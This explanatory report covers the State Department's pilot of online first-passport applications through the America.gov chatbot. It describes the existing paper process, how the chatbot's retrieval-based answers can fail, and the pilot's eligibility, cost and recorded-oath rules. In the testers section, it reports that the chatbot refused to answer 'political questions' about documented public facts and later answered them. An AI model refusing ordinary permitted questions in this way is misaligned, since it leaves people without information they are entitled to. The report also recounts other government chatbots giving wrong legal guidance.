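# The State Department's pilot of online first-passport applications through America.gov

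## How did Americans get a first passport before the pilot?

A United States passport is a travel document that attests to the holder's identity and nationality. The Department of State issues it to US citizens and non-citizen nationals. In November 2026, the Department announced a pilot that lets people who have never had a passport apply online through America.gov, the federal government's AI chatbot, as Dille (2026) reported in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*. Until then, first-time applicants had to go to a post office, courthouse or similar place and swear before an authorised person that their application was true. People outside the pilot still apply that way.

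### Two questions, two sets of papers

Before issuing a passport, the State Department has to determine the applicant's identity, nationality and entitlement, according to its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2025). Entitlement is mostly a matter of legal bars, such as unpaid child support. Most of the paperwork concerns identity and nationality, and proof of one isn't necessarily proof of the other. An Ohio birth certificate shows that a child with a certain name was born there on a certain day, but it has no photograph to show that the applicant is that person. A driver's licence has a photograph but doesn't prove citizenship, since states also license drivers who are not citizens. The procedure therefore uses both documents, matching the applicant's face to the licence and the name and date of birth on the licence to the birth certificate.

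The State Department's *Application for a U.S. Passport* (2025) requires a birth certificate to come from the city, county or state of birth, name the parents, and bear the registrar's signature and the office's seal. The registrar must also have filed it within a year of the birth. Applicants with a late certificate, or none, must instead submit records from early in life, such as a hospital birth record, a baptismal certificate, school or census records, a family Bible or a newspaper birth announcement. Older blood relatives can add sworn statements.

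People born abroad submit different documents. An immigrant who became a citizen submits a Certificate of Naturalization, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) gives to new citizens. Someone who became a citizen through a parent's naturalization, and has no certificate of their own, may need the parent's certificate, a foreign birth certificate with a translation, proof of admission as a permanent resident, and evidence of living in the United States afterwards.

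Proof of identity is simpler. The applicant shows a government ID with a photo that is a good likeness, usually a driver's licence, and brings a second ID if the first comes from another state. Three documents can prove both citizenship and identity: an earlier US passport, a Certificate of Naturalization and a Certificate of Citizenship, which some citizens born abroad hold.

### The appointment

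Applicants for a first passport use Form DS-11. They can fill it in on the State Department's website, but they have to print it on single-sided sheets and leave it unsigned, according to the Department's instructions page, *Apply for Your Adult Passport*. They submit the form with their original proof of citizenship, a photocopy of that proof, a photocopy of both sides of their photo ID, and a recent colour photograph two inches square. The Department does not accept electronic birth certificates.

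The applicant takes all this to an acceptance facility, which is a post office, library, court clerk's office or other office that the Department has authorised to receive applications. Post offices generally expect an appointment, though some have limited walk-in hours, according to the Postal Service's *Passports* page. People travelling within 14 days can try to get an appointment at one of the Department's own passport agencies.

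In February 2026 the Department counted over 7,500 facilities in the network and said that 99% of the population lived within 20 miles of one, as Newsday (2026) reported. It gave these figures during a dispute over its order that libraries run by nonprofit organisations stop taking applications. The Department said federal law bars non-governmental bodies from collecting and keeping the fee. It put the loss at under 1% of the network, or at most about 75 facilities. The American Library Association estimated that about 1,400 libraries could be affected, but that number depends on how many of them offered passport services. The loss can also matter more locally than the national figures suggest. Perry County, Pennsylvania, had two facilities for 556 square miles and lost the one in a library.

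The agent at the counter follows a fairly mechanical routine. The Commerce Department's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for an office that handles passport applications for the department's own staff, divides it into thirteen steps. The agent compares the applicant's face with the passport photograph, the ID photograph and the photocopy of the ID to confirm that they all show the same person. The agent then checks that the citizenship document is of an acceptable kind and writes down the details of the ID.

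The applicant next takes an oath, which is based in statute. The agent raises their right hand and asks the applicant to swear or affirm that the statements in the application are true and that the picture is "a genuine, current photograph of you". The applicant signs only after taking the oath, while the agent watches. Anyone who signed at home has to strike out the signature and sign again. The agent adds a signature, the date, the facility's seal and two identification numbers.

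This swearing and signing is formally called execution, and the applicant pays the facility a separate fee for it. The form is not a valid application without the agent's entries. If the agent starts those entries but cannot finish them, Commerce instructs the agent to shred the form and have the applicant fill in a new one.

The State Department's *Passports* (2007), a rule the Department has since amended in part, requires agents to be adult US citizens or nationals who are permanent employees, have been trained for the task and have no felony convictions. Agents certify that the applicant appeared in person, presented proper identification, submitted a photograph that is a true likeness, took the oath and signed in front of them. They also check that the envelope contains proof of citizenship, but passport examiners decide whether that proof is sufficient.

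### Adjudication and the wait

The facility mails the whole package, including the original birth certificate, to a payment processing centre, or "lockbox", which the Treasury Department administers. Staff there open and sort the packages, process the fees and enter the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Department Passport Services* (2024). The lockbox then sends the package to a passport agency or centre, of which the State Department had 29 in late 2024.

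There a passport specialist adjudicates the application, which means deciding whether to issue the passport. According to *Passport Processing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the specialist reviews the evidence of identity and citizenship, looks for signs of fraud and checks the applicant's details against databases of people who may not qualify. Other systems, including one at the Social Security Administration, help confirm identity and citizenship.

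The specialist ordinarily never sees the applicant and gets only a photocopy of the photo ID. The applicant shows the original at the counter, where a postal clerk or librarian compares it with the applicant's face. That comparison happens only once, and the specialist relies on the agent's certification of it. The agent also takes a first look at the citizenship evidence, but the specialist examines the original of that evidence, with access to the databases.

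The examination is usually quick. Officials told GAO that a specialist could normally adjudicate an average of 200 paper applications a day, or less than two and a half minutes each in an eight-hour day. That figure does not separate first applications from renewals, and first applications presumably take longer.

After approval, one of two print centres, in Arkansas and Arizona, produces the passport, which is then sent by post. The State Department's *Get Your Processing Time* allows up to two weeks for the application to arrive, four to six weeks for routine processing and up to two weeks for delivery, so a passport can take up to ten weeks in total. Paying for expedited service cuts processing to two or three weeks. The birth certificate or naturalisation certificate comes back in a separate envelope up to four weeks after the passport, so an applicant may be without it for about three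 months.

These times depend heavily on staffing and demand. From May to July 2023, routine processing averaged 10.5 weeks, about double the 5.2 weeks of the same months in 2019, after applications surged during a shortage of specialists. GAO also found that boxes of pending paper applications filled hallways and breakrooms. Officials at the National Passport Center in New Hampshire contacted the local fire marshal, partly to make sure the floor could hold the weight of the boxes.

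### Who can skip the appointment

The DS-11 is also the form for children and for adults whose last passport is lost, stolen or damaged, or was issued before they turned 16 or more than 15 years ago. Most other adults with an earlier passport use a shorter form, the DS-82. *Passports* (2026), a rule the State Department proposed in August, restates these age and date limits and the requirement that the earlier passport was a ten-year one. USPS directs people who qualify to renew by mail or online and will not take a renewal at the counter. To renew by mail, they must enclose the old passport, undamaged, and be able to document any change of name. They sign the form at home under penalty of perjury and do not meet an agent.

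The Department explained this difference in its 2007 rule, in response to a member of the public who wrote that passports were "as easy to get as turning on a water faucet" and that everybody should have to apply in person. The Department replied that the first application is designed to verify citizenship and identity, and that both have already been verified by the time someone renews. Staff can immediately call up the earlier record and compare the new photograph with the old one. The Department added that automated and criminal checks work just as well when the applicant is absent, and that requiring everyone to appear would put an unacceptable burden on applicants and offices.

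Only part of that reply is specific to renewals. A database search doesn't require a first-time applicant to appear in person either, but the Department has no earlier record for that applicant, with a passport photograph already tied to a verified person. The rule's wording fits this reading, since it requires first-time applicants to appear "to assist in establishing identity" and does not give proof of citizenship as a reason. The argument explains less well why adults who have lost a passport must appear, since the Department has their record and photograph. They lack the old passport, which people renewing by mail must send in.

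### How many people, and how much of their time

The Department issued a record 24.5 million passports in fiscal year 2024, more than four times the number in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its February 2025 notice about the DS-11, the Department estimated 12,669,500 applications a year at 85 minutes each, or 17,948,460 hours. For the DS-82, the State Department (2025) estimated 8,321,500 renewals at 40 minutes each, or about 5.5 million hours. By these estimates, the DS-11 accounts for about 60% of applications on the two forms and three quarters of the time spent on them.

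Both annual totals are estimates. The renewal total is an average of the State Department's projections for fiscal years 2025 to 2027, and the DS-11 total probably has a similar origin. Such projections can change considerably. The Department first projected 8.9 million renewals for fiscal 2027 and then, in the proposed rule of August 2026, 10.5 million. Still, the combined total of 21 million applications a year is close to the 21.6 million that GAO reports the Department received in fiscal 2023.

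According to the State Department's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement*, the 85 minutes include searching for and gathering the information, providing it along with any documents, and reviewing the result. The statement does not mention traveling to the facility or waiting at the counter, so applying may well take longer. The figure of 12.67 million is much too high as a count of adults seeking a first passport, because it also includes children and people replacing lost, damaged or very old passports. The Department's notice does not break the figure down by group.

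## What is America.gov, and how far can its answers be trusted?

Applicants in the pilot start at America.gov, which President Trump launched on 29 September 2026 at an event in Washington. The site opens with a chat box, much like ChatGPT's, where people can ask about federal services in their own words. Its slogan is that it turns "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). At launch it could only give information, but the plan is for people to complete applications there too, with passports among the first.

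### Who built it

The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and technologists, built America.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA) operates it and also runs Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service.

Trump created the studio by executive order in August 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), places it within the White House Office and requires it to advise agencies on standardised design and on cutting duplicate design costs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the aim as improving the "usability and aesthetics" of federal services. The order also created the post of Chief Design Officer, which Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, holds. Before America.gov, the studio designed TrumpRx, a site that lists discounted cash prices for prescription drugs, according to Government Executive (2026). A price list is much simpler than a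 chatbot, which writes new text for every question.

Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, describes the partnership's purpose as using Gemini, Google's AI model, to help 100 million people get federal services faster, which is a goal rather than a count of actual users. Gebbia told reporters that the site also uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Scribner noted that America.gov doesn't prominently identify its models.

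At the launch, Trump also signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. The order, number 14432, makes Login.gov the site's authentication service, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). People can ask questions without an account but will therefore have to sign in to use the services that agencies add.

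### What it could do at launch

Users can type a question or speak it in English, Spanish or French, then ask follow-up questions and rate the reply. The chatbot covers benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Someone asking about Social Security retirement benefits, for example, learns the earliest age to start, where to apply and what information to have ready. Users can also upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask what it means.

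The chatbot declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. When Scribner tried one of the site's own suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?", the chatbot declined to give investment advice but then listed methods that families commonly use, so the refusal was mostly a disclaimer. Something similar may happen with passports, because people will ask whether someone is a US citizen, which is a legal question.

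At launch, America.gov could guide a person through an application but not file one. According to a page on upcoming features, forms, applications and renewals would be "all in one place" by early 2027. Examples included enrolling in Medicare, applying for a passport and finding a federal job.

### Phase two

By November the schedule for passports had moved up slightly. Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, told the programme Fed Gov Today that online passport applications would start to "come live in December of this year". She expected the "vast majority of Americans" to be able to apply online by the end of 2027. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reported the interview.

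Bati called the launch phase one and said phase two was for delivering on its promises. Integration with Login.gov is "one of the biggest things" in phase two. People will arrive through America.gov, sign in through Login.gov and then see the services available to them. Konkel (2026) reports in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* that the studio had been working with GSA since July to make Login.gov easier to use, with GSA deciding what to change.

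Bati also said the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the functions people will reach through the site. For passports, America.gov is a "doorway" to a system that the State Department hosts, and the chatbot does not adjudicate applications. Bati spent 19 years at the Department before joining the studio on a temporary assignment in July, and so would know the Department's side well.

A passport specialist still checks the evidence, so a chatbot error shouldn't by itself cause a passport to be issued to the wrong person. It can still lead an applicant to the wrong form, or persuade someone who qualifies that they don't. Bati prefers to measure success by the number of hours Americans save at home. A fair version of that measure would subtract the hours people lose to incorrect guidance.

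### How a chatbot answers from official pages

A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training. Asked about a passport fee, it may give an old figure or make one up. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a set of trusted pages and then has the model answer from what it found. A typical system works like this:

1. Software copies the official pages and cuts them into short passages.
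2. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a question comes in, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is $\frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$, which is near 1 when the two are close in meaning. Many systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search.
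4. The language model receives the question and the best few passages, along with an instruction to rely on them, and writes an answer.
5. The system adds links to the pages that the passages came from.

America.gov's statement that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources" fits this design, but it would equally fit a live web search restricted to government pages, which skips the first two steps. Neither Scribner nor Oberoi reports which method the site uses, how often it refreshes any stored copies, how it divides the work between Gemini and Grok, or whether anything checks an answer against its source before the user sees it. The size of the collection is also a little unclear, because the slogan gives the figure as 29,000 websites, while Oberoi writes of more than 29,000 official sources. A single website can hold thousands of pages, so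 the difference could be large.

### Where errors can still enter

The search can return the wrong page. Instructions for a first passport and for a renewal use mostly the same words, so their embeddings will probably be close together, and a question such as "how do I get a new passport?" could match either. The model may then accurately summarise the renewal page for someone who has never had a passport and needs the first-passport instructions.

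An official page can also be out of date. Routine passport processing took about twice as long in the summer of 2023 as in 2019, so an old page on waiting times could be badly off. The State Department proposed new passport rules in August 2026, and a proposal on a government website can read much like a rule in force. The White House promised in its press release an "up-to-date answer" to any question, which is hard to deliver with a collection this size.

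A third source of error is a faulty summary of the correct page. Passport rules often set several conditions that must all be met, and a model that shortens a page to three sentences may omit one. The answer still links to the correct page, which can make it look more reliable than it is. A careful reader who opens the link will catch the mistake. The link helps less when the search picked the wrong page, because the answer will match that page.

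These risks compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the right page 97% of the time, the page is current 99% of the time, and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time. If the three are independent, all of them go right in about 93% of cases ($0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.97$), leaving about 7% of answers at risk.

Users can also introduce errors by leaving out a relevant fact. The site encourages people to be specific about their dates, state and circumstances, but someone new to passports may not know which circumstances matter. The promise that answers come from official websites can't fully cover answers about an uploaded letter, because they depend partly on the letter itself.

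### What testers found

Reporters and bloggers started trying the chatbot within hours of the launch. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* describes it as useful but expresses uncertainty about trusting "where this is going", given the plan to extend it to passports and Medicare. The review assesses the experience of using the site and gives no error rate.

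In the Associated Press article *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*, Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026) asked America.gov about subjects on which Trump's claims conflict with the federal record. Bruce (2026) did much the same a few days later in *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*. The table summarizes their questions and the answers.

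| Tester | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kinnard and colleagues | Fraud in the 2020 election | Official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome |
| Kinnard and colleagues | Trump running in 2028 | The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected more than twice, and Trump has been elected twice |
| Kinnard and colleagues | The Pentagon | Headquarters of the Department of Defense |
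| Kinnard and colleagues | Causes of climate change | Recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions |
| Kinnard and colleagues | Presidents who declined their pay | Washington, Hoover and Kennedy, before Trump |
| Bruce | Whether Biden won in 2020 | Yes, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| Bruce | Whether Mexico paid for the border wall | No official record shows that it did |

Most of these answers are right. The one on pay is doubtful about George Washington, who offered to serve without a salary but accepted the one Congress set. The problem with the Pentagon answer is the department's name. Trump signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the Department of Defense as the Department of War, so official pages may carry either name, and relying on official sources doesn't settle which to use.

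The chatbot's answers also changed. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply to questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. But Bruce, who published on 2 October, got a direct answer about who won the election. The operators may have reversed the restriction, or it may have depended on how the question was worded. Either way, a test on one day may not show how the chatbot will answer the next day.

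These tests are only weak evidence that the chatbot's passport answers can be trusted. They are mildly reassuring in that it initially followed federal records even where the president disputes them. But the questions in the table concern well-documented public facts, and none involves a form, a fee or a person's eligibility. Oberoi used a passport renewal as an example and showed that the reply came with sources, but did not check it against the rules. Public-sector technologists were less enthusiastic about the site, according to FedScoop. They thought it should be judged on whether it could securely make services easier to use, and that it could not yet do so.

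A handful of questions couldn't establish an error rate. If a tester asked ten randomly chosen passport questions and every answer was correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because a chatbot that errs that often would get all ten right about one time in 20 ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The sample would also have to include awkward cases, such as late birth certificates and citizenship through a parent.

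### Chatbots in London and New York

Britain's Government Digital Service built a similar tool, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using pages on the UK government's website, and published the results of its first trial in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users who gave feedback found the answers useful. But the Digital Service concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and found that the model had made things up in some cases. It also found that some users underestimated the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Some users of America.gov seem likely to do the same because of the site's name and its presidential launch.

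New York City's chatbot for business owners gave worse answers. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. City or state law forbids both practices.

Both cases involve models much older than those available to America.gov, so their error rates probably overstate the problem today. Newer models read pages much more accurately, but that helps less when the search returns an outdated page or the user leaves out a fact that decides the answer. The British trial also shows that satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for checking answers against the rules, because people who ask a chatbot about a rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

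### What a wrong answer would cost

A 24-year-old woman who got her only passport at 15 might ask America.gov whether she can renew it. She received it within the last 15 years but before she turned 16, so she needs Form DS-11 rather than the renewal form, DS-82. A chatbot that applies only the 15-year limit would tell her to renew by mail.

Suppose she follows that advice 12 weeks before a trip. By the State Department's published times, her envelope may take two weeks to arrive. If staff spot the problem four weeks into processing, she has lost six weeks and still has no valid application. A new DS-11 with routine service can take up to ten weeks, which would have been fast enough if she had received the correct answer on day one, but now brings the total to 16. Even expedited service would take seven weeks, with two for mailing, three for processing and two for delivery, and she has only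 six left. She would probably end up trying for one of the urgent appointments at a passport agency.

This is a bad case, and the Department might catch the mistake earlier. The opposite error does less harm. A man who qualifies for renewal but is told to apply in person will lose an afternoon looking for his birth certificate and going to a post office, which doesn't take renewals at the counter. If he completed the DS-11 anyway, the extra paperwork would take 45 minutes by the Department's estimates, not counting the trip.

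Both could avoid the trouble by opening the linked State Department page and checking each condition, although that means doing much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save them. Checking matters most when the question is whether the applicant is a citizen. Someone who is wrongly told that a parent's naturalization made them a citizen could, in good faith, swear to a false statement on a passport application.

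## What does the pilot allow, and how does an application proceed?

The pilot lets a limited group of adults complete a DS-11 from home, including the oath, which they record on video. *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday* (Sanchez, 2026), an article on a news site for Cuban readers, gives the most detailed press account of the rules. It summarises Public Notice 13173, the Federal Register notice in which the State Department set out the pilot. The article appeared on 14 November, two days before the start date, so it covers the Department's plans but not applicants' experiences.

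### From Rubio's promise to the November notice

Secretary of State Marco Rubio first outlined the idea around the start of July 2026, at a reception for a passport commemorating the country's 250th anniversary. Applicants would take their passport photos with a phone or computer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio plan would allow users to upload passport photos using their phones* (2026). Rubio said people would apply "online entirely, for the most part", but he did not say whether first-time applicants or children would qualify, according to Biometric Update's *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification*.

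Rubio was more definite at the launch of America.gov on 29 September, saying that Americans would be able to apply for a first passport "entirely online" from the following year. The administration gave no exact date, according to IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026). Congress had already told the Department to open its online renewal service to most applicants, including adults seeking a first passport. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026) traces that instruction to the State Department's authorisation act for fiscal year 2025.

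Rubio justified the change mostly by the trouble and expense of the existing procedure. He said the Department's website has plenty of information, but applicants then face a "maze" of forms, appointments and queues. He argued that an industry had grown up around this. Some websites charge for forms that the government gives away, others charge for appointments that are free to book, and they collect their customers' most sensitive personal details, according to *Marco Rubio Unveils Major Changes for U.S. Passport Process Starting in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026). *EEUU permitirá solicitar el pasaporte íntegramente por Internet a partir de 2027* (Europa Press, 2026) lists the plan's two aims as curbing these private services and speeding up public ones.

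The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who applies on an official site has no form to print and no appointment to book, so they have no reason to pay a middleman for either. But middlemen also profit from confusion about where to apply, which can persist when applications move online. The Department seems to expect this. It warns that nobody else may sign or submit an application for an applicant, and that websites offering to do so may be fraudulent and may expose applicants' addresses and Social Security numbers. The pilot could even help such sites for a while, since most people who search for a way to get a first passport online won't qualify, and some may turn to a site that claims to accept them.

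The pilot came earlier than Rubio had promised, but for far fewer people. Dille reported it on Friday 13 November, and Sanchez published the details the next day. It was due to start on Monday 16 November and is set to end on 20 November 2027. The Department says the pilot will gather information to help it decide whether to accept DS-11s online permanently. On 2 November, two weeks before the planned start, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that first-time applicants would need to verify their applications in person, as the law requires, so it doesn't seem to have expected the pilot to use a recorded oath.

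Other dates have also been reported. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio spoke of online passport applications going live in December 2026, and at least one outlet, citing the government website ShareAmerica, gives December for most first-time applicants. Part of the conflict may come from confusing two services. The White House said in September that passport renewals would reach America.gov before the end of 2026, with first applications to follow under the State Department's own plan, so Bati may have meant renewals. That doesn't explain the ShareAmerica date, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot that starts with small groups. To serve most first-time applicants in December, the Department would have to admit people with US birth certificates within about six weeks of opening, before it had learned much from other applicants. 2027 is the safer assumption for a US-born adult.

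Bati also forecast that the vast majority of Americans would be able to apply online by the end of 2027, only six weeks after the pilot ends. That leaves the Department little time to assess the full results and then open the service to everyone, so it presumably intends to widen the pilot while it runs.

It is not clear whether anyone has applied yet. The pilot should have been open for almost three weeks by 5 December, but neither the Department nor any reporter appears to have published a count of applications, a first-hand account of applying, or confirmation that the service opened on time. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because a service that few people can use might well open with little publicity.

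### Who can apply

The first phase is for adults in the United States who are applying for a first passport with a Certificate of Naturalization, or who have held a passport before but don't qualify to renew it with a DS-82. The table, based on Sanchez's account, shows how this applies to different applicants.

| Applicant | Position |
|---|---|
| Adult with a Certificate of Naturalization, applying for a first passport | Can apply in the first phase |
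| Adult who has had a passport but cannot use the DS-82 | Can apply in the first phase |
| Adult with a US birth certificate, applying for a first passport | Must wait for a later phase |
| Adult with a Certificate of Citizenship | Must wait for a later phase |
| Adult with a Consular Report of Birth Abroad, which US consulates issue for children born to citizens overseas | Must wait for a later phase |
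| Applicant outside the United States | Must wait for a later phase |
| Anyone under 18 | Must use the paper process |
| Anyone who needs to submit an affidavit or court order | Must use the paper process |

Applicants also need an ID that Login.gov recognises. This can be a driver's licence or ID card from a state, the District of Columbia or a US territory, or a current US passport book or card. A licence stored on a phone doesn't count. Login.gov can accept passports because GSA arranged with the State Department to use official passport records to check identity. People who have never had a passport need a licence or ID card. But a 19-year-old who got a passport at 15 could use it as ID, because it lasts five years, even though they were too young when it was issued to renew it now.

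The 24-year-old whom a chatbot might wrongly send to the renewal form would also qualify, wherever she was born, because she has held a passport. People whose last passport is more than 15 years old seem to qualify for the same reason. People who have lost a valid passport also seem to qualify, though Sanchez doesn't discuss them.

Most US-born adults who have never had a passport can't yet apply online, because they prove citizenship with a birth certificate. Sanchez reports no date for the phase that will accept one. For now, they still have to apply in person, for example by appointment at a post office, while an immigrant who became a citizen last month can apply online.

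Sanchez gives no reason for this order, but a plausible one is that some records are easier to check remotely. Certificates of Naturalization come from a single federal agency, which presumably can look one up by number, and former passport holders are in the State Department's own files. Birth certificates come from many separate registrars, so checking them remotely takes more work. The emphasis on USCIS certificates makes it unclear whether people who naturalised before 2003 qualify. USCIS did not exist then, so their certificates came from its predecessor or from a court.

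The exclusion for affidavits and court orders will mostly affect people with complicated documents. Someone who changed their name by court order after naturalising would probably have to apply on paper, as would someone who relies on a relative's sworn statement. They are also the most likely to need help with the form, so excluding them from an early trial makes some sense. But the first results will come from relatively easy cases and may look better than results for the whole population would.

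The naturalised group is a small share of DS-11 applicants. The United States naturalised roughly 800,000 to a million people a year from 2021 to 2024, which is 6% to 8% of the 12.67 million DS-11 applications a year that the State Department estimated in the Federal Register. This is only a rough guide to demand, since some new citizens don't apply for a passport straight away and some people who naturalised years ago have never had one. The number of new citizens may also be falling. McDonnell (2026), in *Naturalization in the U.S. is on the decline*, reported in October that there were fewer naturalisation ceremonies, with some cancelled this year, and that citizenship applications faced more scrutiny and delay. The number of former passport holders who can't use the DS-82 is harder to estimate, and they could be the larger group.

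People who qualify for the pilot can still apply at a post office instead. According to IANS, the executive order on America.gov requires that people keep access to existing in-person, telephone and postal services.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose Danilo Reyes, a 41-year-old living in Toledo, Ohio, became a citizen in October 2026. He has never had a US passport and wants to visit his mother in the Philippines in the spring.

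The applicant starts at America.gov, where he answers questions to establish whether he is eligible. Software handles this stage before any official looks at the answers, but it is unclear from the reports what kind of software it is. Rubio said that people would tell America.gov what they were trying to do and it would walk them through each step, which sounds like the chatbot. Sanchez mentions only a set of questions, which could just as well be an ordinary questionnaire. A questionnaire would be the better choice because the conditions are few and most have yes-or-no answers, so simple code can apply them the same way every time.

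Reyes qualifies, so the site sends him to Login.gov for identity proofing. He presents his Ohio driver's licence, takes a liveness check on camera, enters his Social Security number and confirms his address. Sanchez says the liveness check uses facial recognition to confirm that he is a living person and not an automated program. However, a liveness check shows only that a real face is in front of the camera. To confirm that the face is Reyes's, software must also compare it with the photograph on his licence, which a postal clerk would do by eye. These checks are automated, and the chatbot has no evident part in them.

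He then goes back to America.gov to complete the application. His basic details should already be filled in, since Rubio's plan was for Login.gov to supply them. Reyes reviews them and adds his USCIS registration number, an emergency contact and his occupation. He also uploads a passport photo, which he can take at home and retake as often as he likes. If the chatbot has a role at this stage, it is to explain the online form. Mismatches may also appear here. New citizens sometimes change their names when they naturalise, and if Reyes did so but hasn't updated his licence, the name from Login.gov will not match the one on his certificate.

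Paper applicants have to send in their naturalisation certificate, but it is less clear what online applicants do with theirs. Sanchez's list of steps includes the registration number but doesn't mention uploading or mailing the certificate. The Department may plan to find the naturalisation in USCIS's records, or the list may have left out the upload. If Reyes can keep the original at home, that would be one of the pilot's main benefits, because the certificate may be his only proof of citizenship until the passport arrives.

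Reyes pays the fee and finishes by recording himself taking the oath, with no official present. He recites a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that all the information he has given is true. An agent at a counter can see whether someone else is prompting the applicant. A person who watches the video later may notice that Reyes is reading under pressure, but can't see who is behind the camera or ask him a question on the spot. Whether a recorded oath meets the legal requirement is a separate question.

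Sanchez writes that a "passport agent" then reviews the recording and the other materials before processing the application. This presumably means a Department employee, since the agents who take oaths at post offices and libraries have no role in the pilot. A Department employee must then adjudicate the application, and this may or may not be the same person.

Reyes may learn of any problem with the application sooner than a paper applicant would have in the past. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department told Congress in January 2026 that it was developing electronic letters to notify applicants of errors and let them respond more quickly. The Department already sends automatic status updates to applicants who give an email address. Neither feature is specific to the pilot.

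Once a specialist approves the application, the Department prints the passport and mails it to Reyes. Sanchez gives no processing time for the pilot. If the usual routine times apply, Reyes will have his passport within eight weeks, compared with up to ten for a paper application, because he doesn't have to mail his application. Reviewing videos could reduce the time saved if the Department is short of staff.

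### What it costs

Reyes pays $165, the same as he would at a post office. The application fee for an adult passport book is $130, which the Congressional Research Service breaks down into a $28 filing fee, a $22 surcharge for the costs of increased demand and an $80 security surcharge. The remaining $35 is the execution fee.

When someone applies at an acceptance facility, such as a post office or library, the facility keeps the $35 fee to cover the cost of handling the application. The pilot doesn't use these facilities, but the Department still charges the fee because, it says, it has to review the recorded oath and the evidence of identity. This is fair in principle, since the pilot moves the work to the Department's own staff.

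It is harder to say whether the work costs $35. If the review takes five minutes, about twice as long as specialists need on average to adjudicate a whole paper application, the fee would come to $420 per hour of staff time. Some of the money may go towards the Login.gov checks and building and running the system, but Sanchez reports no breakdown. The pilot should give the Department a much better estimate of the cost than it can make now.

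Applicants save the price of a printed photo and a trip to a facility, which may be worth more than the execution fee to someone paid by the hour. Paper applicants can pay $60 for expedited service. It's not clear whether the pilot offers this, so anyone traveling soon should check before applying online.

### Which parts use AI, and which parts people do

The chatbot's clearest role in the pilot is to bring people to the application and perhaps guide them through it. The pilot makes a bigger change by dividing the counter agent's work between automated checks and Department staff.

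| Task | Paper DS-11 | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which form and process apply | Applicant, from the instructions | America.gov, from the applicant's answers |
| Comparing the applicant's face with the photo ID | Agent, in person | Login.gov's software |
| Checking that the passport photo is a good likeness | Agent, in person | Probably Department staff, from the submitted materials |
| Hearing the oath | Agent, in person | Department staff, from a recording |
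| Deciding whether to issue the passport | Passport specialist | Passport specialist |

The face comparison is probably the most important use of AI in this table. Unlike a chatbot, facial recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers, measures how close the two sets are and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. A false match could do more harm than bad advice from the chatbot, because it could help someone get a passport in another person's name unless Department staff catch the error.

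Staff's chances of catching it depend on what Login.gov passes on. If they receive an image of the licence along with the passport photo and the video, they can compare all three. That is more than a specialist gets with a paper DS-11. But if Login.gov sends only a message that the applicant passed, staff will have to rely on its check, much as specialists now rely on the agent's certification. Sanchez writes that the Department reviews "identity evidence", which suggests that staff receive more than a pass result but doesn't confirm it.

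The Department's January 2026 plan describes a separate pilot of a "rules-based adjudication module" that would speed up low-risk applications under human oversight. Rules-based software applies fixed tests, such as whether two dates of birth agree. Congress has asked the Department to use more such tools on renewals while keeping human officers to authorise passports. Neither Sanchez nor the Congressional Research Service connects the module with online DS-11s. It would also be odd to start with first-time applicants, because the Department has no earlier passport record to check their answers against.

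## Can an oath on video replace an oath before an official?

When Danilo Reyes, the hypothetical new citizen from Toledo, records his oath at home, no official is watching. Federal law requires first-time applicants to swear before someone the Secretary of State has authorised, and State Department regulations require them to appear in person. The Department can argue, though not very well, that a recorded oath satisfies the statute, but such an oath is much harder to reconcile with the regulations.

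As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the recorded oath, and nobody appears to have published a legal objection to it. The arguments on both sides in this section are therefore analysis rather than positions taken by parties to a dispute.

### The statute and the regulations

Section 213 of title 22 of the United States Code, *Application for passport; verification by oath of initial passport*, requires all applicants to sign and submit a written application. Those who have never had a US passport must also swear to it "before a person authorized and empowered by the Secretary of State" to administer oaths. Until 1968, the law required an oath for every passport application, and anyone with the power to administer oaths could administer it. Congress then dropped the requirement for people who had already had a passport and let the Secretary choose who could administer the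 oath to everyone else.

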